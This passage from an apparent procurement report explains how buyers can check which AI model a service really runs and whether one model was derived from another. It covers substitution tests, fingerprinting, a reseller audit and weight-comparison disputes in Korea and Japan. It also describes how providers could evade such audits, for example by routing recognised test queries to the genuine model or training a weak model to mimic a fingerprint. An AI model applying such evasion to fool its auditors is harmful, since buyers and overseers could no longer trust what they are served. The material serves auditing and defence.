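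A bill of materials can go out of date within months. One made for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been wrong by the end of the summer, because Anthropic had changed the substitute model. The 48-hour update in the defence amendment would show the agency what is running now. To investigate an older answer, the agency would need the list from that date, so the contract should require the integrator to keep every old version. Only the request logs could show which of the listed models gave the answer. AI agents are even harder to list, because a system may start an agent for a single task, give it access to outside tools and shut it down minutes later. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that no list of components fully captures what such a system is doing at a given moment.

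### Trade secrets

Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, so the fields an agency most needs to trace a model's ancestry will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep those fields and have the supplier mark the gaps, partly in the hope that visible blanks will embarrass developers into disclosing more. CISA allows authors to withhold information but says that buyers may treat a list as incomplete if essential details are missing. An agency could use that as a reason to prefer a competitor that discloses more, if one exists.

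Keeping the lists confidential would address some of the vendors' fears. The defence amendment would have the Pentagon set strict access controls for the lists it collects. But confidentiality wouldn't persuade a developer that refuses to tell even its customers what it trained its models on.

An agency can often ask a narrower question. To comply with the DeepSeek order, it only needs to know whether any DeepSeek model is among Model A's ancestors and whether the developer trained Model A on DeepSeek's answers. A developer can answer both questions in writing without revealing much to a competitor. Friedman and Leiserson cite a precedent in hardware, where Congress requires contractors to certify that they don't use chips from three named Chinese companies. But the agency has to know which names to ask about, and it has to ask every developer again after each new exclusion order.

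## Can a buyer tell from the answers which model is responding?

The hash of Model A was unknown in the invented bill of materials, but the agency can still question the service and study the answers. This is often enough to detect that a provider has swapped in a quite different model. It works much less well if the provider has only quantized the model or sends a small share of requests to a cheaper one.

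### A comparison of two distributions

A language model can answer the same question in different ways. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. One odd answer therefore doesn't prove that a different model is responding. An auditor needs to collect many answers from the service and compare them with those of a reference model, which is a copy or official service known to be authentic.

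*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this question as a statistical test. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to question x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the delivered service. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for all the questions the buyer cares about, and the alternative is that P and Q differ for at least some of those questions.

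Such a test can raise a false alarm about an honest service or miss a real difference. Auditors usually set the threshold so that an honest service triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time. The chance of catching a real difference is called the test's power. A buyer should ask for both the false alarm rate and the power, because a test that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero but can't catch a real difference.

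An alarm means only that P and Q differ. A cheaper model would cause that, but so would a different temperature or an added system prompt. The integrator's prompt and documents affect every answer the benefits assistant gives, so the agency would have to either send its questions to the model without going through the application or give the reference model the same prompt and documents.

### Asking the model its name

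A buyer can't rely on an assistant to identify its own model correctly. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, asked models to identify themselves and got many wrong answers. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4. Of all the models they tested, only one gave its exact version correctly. Developers often train on text that other companies' models wrote, and a model can learn the wrong name from it.

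Cai and colleagues also asked models about their size and quantization, and less than 5% of the answers were correct. They could usually change the name a model gave by writing a different one into the system prompt. An integrator may do this innocently, for instance so that the product introduces itself as "Benefits Assistant". The model name that an API returns with each answer is no better evidence, because the intermediary's software can fill it in.

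### Three methods

**Model Equality Testing.** Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of answers. In their main experiments, the auditor takes 25 questions and collects about ten answers to each from the service and ten from the reference, cutting each answer off after 50 tokens. The auditor then measures how alike any two answers to the same question are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Call that count k. The distance between the two piles is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

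MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two reference answers, and b and b′ are two answers from the service. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two service answers also agree at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the same model produced both sets of answers, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

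To find out whether 6 is a large distance, the auditor can mix the piles, divide them again at random and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

At this sample size, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a mix of quantized and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through a small dataset. It did worse when the auditor had to compare letters instead of tokens, as is usual with commercial services. Under those conditions, it always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time.

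*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor asks the service 100 questions, once each, and generates 100 answers to each question on a local, authentic copy of the model. The auditor then scores every answer. At each token, the local model ranks all the tokens it might have chosen, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens actually used. An answer made up entirely of the local model's first choices scores zero.

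For each question, the auditor then works out where the service's answer falls among the m local ones:

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the local ranking, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch up, something differs. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching, with the n values of r sorted from smallest to largest:

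ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Each term compares the i-th smallest value with its position in a perfectly even spread. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if ω² is larger than 95% of the values chance would produce.

Zhu and colleagues report the test's power, or its chance of detecting substituted answers, averaged over every share of substitution from none to all. The test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, and at least 0.86 against hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards. It was close to useless against 8-bit copies, scoring 0.13 or less.

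**Fingerprinting with chosen questions.** The first two methods only test whether the service is running Model A. Pasquini and colleagues try to identify which model it is running. They started with about 50 questions that models tend to answer differently, such as who created them, requests they should refuse, and sentences that mix languages. A search program then picked the eight that worked best together.

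To build the fingerprints, they put these questions to 42 known models under many different system prompts, temperatures and document-retrieval setups. One program turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learns which patterns belong to which model. The network identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three.

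In a second version, the network reduces a model's answers to a single signature f, and the auditor looks for the closest signature in a database:

best match = the model v for which the cosine similarity of f(service) and f(v) is highest

This version can handle new models without retraining if someone adds their signatures to the database. It was right 81% of the time on models the network had not seen in training. However, a search for the closest match always finds one, even when the true model isn't in the database, so the auditor also needs to check that the match is close enough.

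| | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based uniformity test | LLMmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the service | Text, with known sampling settings | Text, with known sampling settings | Text |
| Reference | Answers from an authentic copy or official service | Authentic weights, run locally | Database of known models' signatures |
| Requests to the service | About 250 | 100 | 8 |
| Good at finding | A different model, 4-bit copies, fine-tuning | The same, and hidden system prompts | Which known model it is |
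| Poor at finding | 8-bit copies | 8-bit copies | Changes within one model version |

Which of these tests an agency can use depends on what reference it can get. The rank-based test works only if the model is open-weight or its developer lends out the weights. Model Equality Testing needs only answers, so if Model A is closed, the agency could open its own account with the developer and collect reference answers there. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also uses an official service as the reference. It asks factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where models differ in which ones they answer correctly. Across 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons.

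### What unofficial resellers delivered

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) examines a grey market of "shadow APIs". These services sell access to leading models in countries where the developers don't offer them, and the services don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the popular ones, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

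Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed fingerprint verification with LLMmap because their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model, but their fingerprints were suspiciously far from the official service's. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two resellers' "DeepSeek-Reasoner" looked like DeepSeek's cheaper chat model, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

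None of these were authorised government resellers. The study excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, and anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. The 45.83% therefore can't be used to estimate how often firms on GSA contracts cheat. The study does show that some sellers substitute models when buyers can't check, and that fairly simple tests can catch them.

The researchers also tested their methods on six services they had set up themselves, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the tests on the advertised models and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. If all 24 commercial endpoints had served the advertised model, a 3% rate of false alarms would have produced about one failure, but eleven failed.

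Some individual matches are less convincing than the total. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, yet its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. A model that small is unlikely to score that close. More likely, the resellers were running another strong model missing from the database, or GPT-5 in an unusual way.

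All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, so a benefits agency that checked only the fingerprint would have accepted it. But it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* suggests that the resellers may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

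There is less evidence about established hosts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, including three of the four on Amazon Bedrock and all four at Perplexity. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. The results don't show that anyone cheated, because legitimate engineering choices also change answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test, but did this work at Stanford.

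### Why subtle substitutions escape

Cai and colleagues tested the available methods on the substitutions a cost-cutting provider would be most likely to make. They trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance, although the same approach separates unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. An 8-bit copy's word choices are nearly the same as the original's, so it has no distinct style for a classifier to detect.

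Ordinary test scores didn't help much either. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. The small difference is reassuring if the agency only wants good answers, but it makes the exam a poor way to detect the copy. Model Equality Testing could sometimes detect 8-bit copies of the larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the copy, it was no more likely to flag the provider than an honest one.

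Comparing probabilities should work better. Some services report the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it chose. A local copy with the same weights should produce the same numbers for the same text, and even slight quantization should change them. But the numbers also vary with the type of chip and the software that runs the model, because computers round their results and a different order of calculation leads to different rounding. A host that processes several customers' requests together may change the order from one minute to the next.

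A tiny shift in token probabilities can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks, and the rest of the answer then differs. Cai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picked the most likely token, and sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. An auditor therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, which can let a lightly quantized model go undetected. Many services don't report token probabilities, and in March 2025 neither Amazon Bedrock nor Anthropic did.

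Even trivial differences in the answers can cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged one host's copy of a Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, penalise repetition to different degrees and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it, so a fair test has to tolerate all these settings. When the researchers raised the alarm thresholds of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test far enough to tolerate them, neither test ever detected a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. These were adapted versions of the tests, run by people promoting a rival method, but tolerating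 honest variation does make substitution harder to detect.

One method uses the difference between a host's settings, which shift all its answers together, and a substitute model, which produces a few answers that stand out. The auditor uses an authentic local copy of the expected model to score how surprising each answer is, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Depending on the model and the length of the answers, six to nine of these in 200 were enough to flag a substitution.

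On 26 endpoints with no substitution, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 10% substitution, the audit's detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, and usually close to 100%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics chip.

The test's main weakness was in telling closely related models apart. When the previous release of a Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the current one and wrote long answers, the test detected the swap at most 7% of the time, even when the old release handled a quarter of the requests. An integrator that quietly left part of its traffic on an old version could be just as hard to catch. The test also raised alarms in 79% to 99% of audits of a host that openly adds its own system prompt. It would probably flag the benefits assistant too unless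 the agency allowed for the integrator's prompt.

### If one request in twenty goes elsewhere

Suppose the integrator sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. The agency has a probe, a question whose answer exposes the cheaper model 90% of the time. A single probe catches the integrator only if it lands on the cheaper model and the answer also gives that model away, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The chance that n independent probes all miss is

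(1 − 0.045)ⁿ

Sending 66 probes gives the agency about a 95% chance of catching the substitution, compared with 37% for ten probes.

This calculation assumes that the genuine model never produces an answer that looks like the cheaper one's. If it does so 1% of the time, and the agency accuses the integrator after the first suspicious answer, the chance of wrongly accusing an honest integrator over 66 probes is 1 − 0.99⁶⁶, or 48%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the genuine model would have to produce such an answer less than once in a thousand probes.

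A more practical solution is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious answers. An honest service gives three or more in 66 probes only about 3% of the time. The dishonest service averages 3.6, but it often gives fewer than three, so detection falls from 95% to about 70%. To restore 95% detection while keeping false alarms under 5%, the agency needs 166 probes and an alarm at five suspicious answers. If 5% of genuine answers look suspicious instead of 1%, it needs roughly 400 probes.

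Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prove a general rule for how the number of probes needed depends on ε, the share of requests sent to another model. If the genuine model almost never triggers the probe, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the share doubles the number of probes. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the share quadruples it.

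The probes ask for random numbers or strings, because models differ in which ones they tend to produce. Among 17 commercial models, telling honest batches of answers from mixed ones took about 64 queries when 5% of requests went to another model, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Those figures come from ranking batches against each other, which is easier than judging a single provider. A more realistic audit with 80 queries detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly close relatives, because a preliminary check found them too hard to tell apart.

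Even a good test can produce many wrong accusations if few sellers cheat. Suppose an agency audits 100 integrators, five of whom substitute models, using a test that catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest firms. It should expect to flag about five cheats and about five honest firms. A single alarm is a good reason to repeat the test with new questions and ask the integrator for its logs, but not to stop payment.

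The formula also assumes that the integrator diverts requests at random. Real routing often depends on the content, as with Claude Fable 5's biology filter. If the benefits assistant sends only long medical letters to the cheaper model, a thousand probes about random numbers will never reach it. The agency should send probes that cover every kind of document its caseworkers use, and calculate how many it needs for each kind. To detect a 5% diversion among medical letters, it would need the full 66 or 166 probes on those letters alone.

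### Providers that know about the tests

All these figures come from providers that were not trying to pass the test. A host that recognised an audit could route it to the genuine model, and it could easily recognise published question lists or a customer who asks the same thing ten times in a row, as Model Equality Testing requires. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid this problem by using ordinary questions that the auditor asks only once. They acknowledge that they have not tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that other researchers have shown that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

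An agency can write its own test questions, keep them secret, and hide them among ordinary casework. This is probably enough to catch an integrator that is careless or has made an honest mistake. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a determined cheat on every service, and they recommend secure hardware that can attest to what it is running.

### A model that exists nowhere else

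No official service offers C-Letters, the subcontractor's fine-tuned translation model, and nobody has published its weights, so the agency has nothing to compare it with. Using its parent, Model C, as the reference wouldn't help, because Model Equality Testing detects fine-tuning fairly well and would probably find a difference the agency already knew about.

Fingerprinting might at least identify the parent model from which a supplied model was derived, but the results so far are poor. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a trial of the fingerprinting tool LLMmap on 22 derived models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11. Comparing the models' weights can be more accurate, if the subcontractor allows it.

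Gao and colleagues point out, however, that an earlier sample from the same service can act as the reference, so the agency can compare C-Letters with itself. On the day it accepts the system, the agency could save ten translations of each of 25 invented letters, then ask for the same translations three months later and run the test. This can only detect a change since the first day, so if the subcontractor delivered the wrong model then and never changed it, the service will pass every time. The agency also has to record the temperature and the system prompt along with the answers, or a harmless change of settings will look like a new model.

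The better solution is to create a reference before a dispute arises. The contract could require the subcontractor to deposit a copy of C-Letters' weights with the agency or a third party, along with the software and settings needed to run it. The agency could then use all three methods, and before acceptance it could check that the deposited copy translates as well as the one it saw demonstrated. A subcontractor that regards the weights as its main asset may refuse, or charge for the deposit. It could instead offer a second, separately run service as the reference, but both services would come from the same supplier, and both could be running the wrong model.

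## Can a buyer tell whether one model was built from another?

In January 2026, the South Korean government had to decide whether the companies it was supporting had built their AI models themselves or started from Chinese ones. The Ministry of Science and ICT was running a contest to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can build on. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research each led a team, and the ministry planned to narrow the five teams to two by the end of the year. Three of the five faced complaints that they had borrowed from Chinese models.

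### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

According to Digital Today, the project notice called for a domestic model that "carries out everything from model design to pre-training" and ruled out fine-tuned foreign models. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Teams could use open-source software, but they had to initialise the model's weights, normally by setting them to random numbers, and train it from there. A developer that starts from another model's weights inherits most of what that model has learned.

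Naver Cloud failed this condition because one component of its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think model, the vision encoder, came from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers a language model can process. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry found Naver had used the encoder's weights without modification. Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had built the core of the model itself. It also said that a different model was its main entry, as Digital Today reported before the decision. Naver told the ministry that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's, but the ministry disregarded this explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun.

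On January 15 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, although it had scored high enough to advance. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* quotes Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, who wanted "concrete, demonstrable efforts to completely reset the weights" and retrain the model on the team's own data. Naver accepted the decision.

Critics questioned whether the rule served the project's purpose. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is whether Korea has the right and ability to modify and run the model. By that standard the Qwen encoder was fairly harmless, because Alibaba can't take back a file that Naver already downloaded under an open licence. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University replied that a model meant for national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Naver could keep using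 the old encoder indefinitely, but that would not show it could build the next one. Naver's model would also inherit any hidden flaw in Alibaba's weights.

Nobody needed a statistical test to settle this case, because Naver acknowledged using the encoder. Upstage denied the accusation against it.

### The accusation against Upstage

On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. He said certain weights in the two models, called LayerNorm weights, had a similarity of 96.8%. If he was right, Upstage had broken the rules of a taxpayer-funded project.

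Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day before about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. According to Digital Today, he presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The logs showed a high initial error rate that fell gradually, as expected when training starts from random weights.

Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model. That figure is right, since 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 such weights each come to about 393,000 out of 100 billion. But he then argued that the other 99.9996% must be completely different. That doesn't follow, because a comparison of LayerNorm weights alone can't show anything about the rest.

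On January 3, Ko apologised, explaining that he had thought it right to alert the public quickly, "before conducting further internal and cross-verification" (Asia Business Daily, *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*). By then his original report was gone, and he had claimed in a later post that Upstage appeared to have reused GLM's training code without crediting it (Asia Business Daily, *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*). Kim replied that Zhipu had never published that code. Upstage did correct the wording of a licence notice for some open-source code it used to run the model, and the ministry's evaluators later criticised it for not crediting open-source models. Neither fault meant that Upstage had copied weights, and it advanced to the next round. In August it was still in the contest, along with SK Telecom, LG AI Research and a newcomer, Motif Technologies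 (Kim and Yoon, 2026, *Dopamo's 4th Round*).

### How unrelated weights can look 99% similar

Ko's mistake is easy to reproduce with two short lists of numbers:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)

b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

The lists have nothing in common except that both hover around 1. Knowing whether a number in a is high or low doesn't help anyone guess the number at the same place in b. Ko used cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

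cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²) = 4.00 / 4.04 = 0.99

The same thing happens with thousands of numbers. Suppose two unrelated lists both average 1 and have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1. The average product is about 1 and the average square is 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so the cosine similarity is about 1/1.01, or 0.99. The score is high because the numbers are all positive and close together.

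LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through a layer of the model, are numbers of this kind. Developers usually start them all at 1, and they remain mostly positive as training changes them. Pearson correlation removes the problem by subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists. In the example, a becomes (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and b becomes (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), so the products cancel out and the correlation is zero.

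Ko's company, Sionic AI, published a corrected analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It added two models for comparison that the accusation should have included: INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which nobody suspected of being related to either model.

| Models compared | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
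| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3, its fine-tuned version | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's measure, Solar was at least as similar to Microsoft's model as to Zhipu's GLM. Sionic AI also compared layers that don't correspond, such as Solar's tenth and GLM's thirtieth. In a fine-tuned copy, matching layers should be much more alike than the others, but the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for matching layers and 0.94 for the rest.

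The corrected figures remove the evidence against Upstage, but they don't prove that it trained its model from scratch. A company that had copied GLM could have reset the LayerNorm weights, which are a small part of the model, and retrained them. Sionic AI itself concludes that these weights can't settle the question, and recommends methods that examine the rest of the model.

Upstage's training record is better evidence than a comparison of weights, which can only rule out the parents somebody thinks of testing. But the record comes from the company under suspicion, as Bradken's test cards did. A government with enough computing power could check part of it by loading one checkpoint, repeating a short stretch of training on the recorded data and seeing whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The ten outside experts on the Korean committee studied the teams' technical reports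 and log files. A buyer that wants this kind of evidence has to ask for it before training begins, because a developer that has deleted its early checkpoints can't honestly recreate them.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

On March 17, 2026, the Japanese technology company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". Rakuten developed the model under GENIAC, a programme run by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the research agency NEDO. GENIAC paid part of the training cost. The announcement describes a model of about 700 billion parameters (weights), developed by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and building on Rakuten's own bilingual data, engineering and research, but does not mention DeepSeek.

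Rakuten published the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, along with a configuration file that tells software how to load the model. Within a day, developers noticed that this file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3", according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). The number of layers, 61, and their width, 7,168, also matched DeepSeek V3.

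The licence had changed too. DeepSeek released V3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. King of Computer Media reports that Rakuten removed the MIT licence file and published the model under a different open licence, Apache 2.0. After complaints, Rakuten added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. The article, which is harshly critical, says Rakuten had not yet commented publicly. It also quotes a Japanese researcher who contrasted this release with RakutenAI-7B, an earlier model that Rakuten had openly said was based on Mistral-7B.

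The configuration file shows which architecture Rakuten used, but not where the weights came from, because a company could fill DeepSeek's architecture with random numbers and train it from there. That seems unlikely for a model of this size, especially given the copyright notice. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can compare them using the tests described below.

Rakuten never claimed in its announcement that it had trained the model from scratch, and adapting a strong open model to Japanese may well be a good use of public money. But the announcement's phrase about the open-source community would be true of almost any model, so a Japanese ministry, or an American agency trying to obey the order against DeepSeek, could not have used it to identify the parent model. The configuration file was more informative only because nobody had edited it. A supplier wanting to hide the parent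 could rename the model type and adjust the loading software in an afternoon.

### Tests that compare weights

Renaming a model doesn't change its weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in weights to test whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. The null hypothesis is that they were, and the test produces a p-value, which is the probability of finding a match at least as close if that hypothesis is true.

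The method depends on the fact that the order of the hidden units in each layer of a model is arbitrary. A layer contains thousands of these units, which each do a small part of the calculation. If someone renumbers them and rearranges their connections to match, the model still gives the same answers. There is therefore no reason for unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in a separately trained model, but unit 7 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 7 in its parent.

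The test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall. It then checks whether the paired units have the same numbers:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's number and its partner's. If every unit pairs with its own counterpart, all the differences are zero and r is 1. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random and r is close to zero. A standard formula turns r into a p-value, and the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

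The researchers ran the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, and it found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose training after Llama 2 included another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta had used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, the test did not flag them as related. This makes it fairer to competing developers, who often train on much the same web pages.

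A dishonest supplier can defeat this version by renumbering the units after copying the model. The researchers built a second version that pairs the units twice, using two parts of each layer that have to be renumbered together. If both parts produce the same pairs, the models are related. The second version worked even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from random weights, and it can compare models of different sizes. Its scores have no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models they behaved as p-values should.

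It can also test parts of a model separately, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when cutting that model down to make a smaller one. A buyer would need to test parts separately in a case like Naver's, because if only the vision encoder is borrowed, comparing the language models could find nothing.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found that multiplying together certain weights within each layer produces the same general pattern even in independently trained models, a problem similar to the one in Ko's analysis. Subtracting that pattern before comparing models cut the average similarity between unrelated models in one benchmark from 0.027 to 0.0015. On 97 pairs of small models, every fine-tuned, trimmed or quantized descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. The method also correctly classified ten public models, three descended from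 Llama 2 and seven with the same design but trained separately. It requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width.

Neither test can show which model was built from the other. If C-Letters, the translation model in the benefits assistant, is related to Model C, it may have been built from Model C, or both may have been built from a third model. Release dates and documents usually show which happened.

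### A scanner for published models

These tests began as research code, and most buyers would want something simpler. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that compares a model with 37 well-known base models. For a typical small model, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from the 15-gigabyte weights file, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. Buyers need such a tool because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model, and nobody verifies the parents that are listed.

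On 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was a parent to identify. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with models that were not the parent. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if all 107 comparisons were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be close to 3%. The tool also worked after quantization. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

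The tool prints the usual scores of unrelated models beside each result, partly because of a dispute over a Huawei model. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the figure alone for days, until someone showed that unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. That range makes 0.927 look much more suspicious than Ko's 96.8%, although it is lower. But the group later lost its public repository, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

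The benefits agency could use such a tool if the subcontractor deposited the weights of C-Letters. Within minutes, the agency could check whether C-Letters came from Model C, as recorded in the bill of materials. It could also check whether the subcontractor had merged in a second model, because the tool can often recover the proportions of a mixture. If the parent model is missing from the database, though, the tool finds no match, and a careless reader could mistake that for proof of originality.

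### Tests that need only answers

Most government buyers never receive the weights, so they need a test that relies on what the models write. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several control models, then counts how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's.

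Suppose C-Letters agrees with Model C on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 450. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap, so the test identifies C-Letters as derived from Model C. If the closest control agreed on 590 prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the test would not identify C-Letters as derived. Model C has to agree with C-Letters significantly more often than every control model does, and the researchers use a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

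Across more than 600 public models, the test detected 80% to 90% of the real parent–child relationships, and 90% to 95% of its detections were correct. The share of correct detections would probably be lower for an agency screening suppliers who had mostly trained their own models, because 383 of the 531 models in the larger benchmark had a parent.

The test can miss a real descendant if heavy fine-tuning has erased its similarity to the parent, or if one of the control models is also a child of the suspected parent, because the suspect then doesn't stand out. It can also find descent where there is none. Two medical models may agree because medical questions have right answers, and if all the controls are general-purpose models, that agreement looks like descent. The researchers also assume that the supplier isn't trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption for a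 newer method, which needs detailed access to the suspected parent but only text from the suspect.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that similar answers are unreliable evidence that one model was built from another. They found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and one built from it. Their test instead uses the order in which the parent saw its training data. A language model predicts examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early, and fine-tuning doesn't entirely erase this difference. If a suspect model also predicts the parent's later examples better than its earlier ones, it was probably built from the parent. If the parent's developer shuffled the training data at random, it can calculate exactly how often an unrelated model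 would show this pattern by chance.

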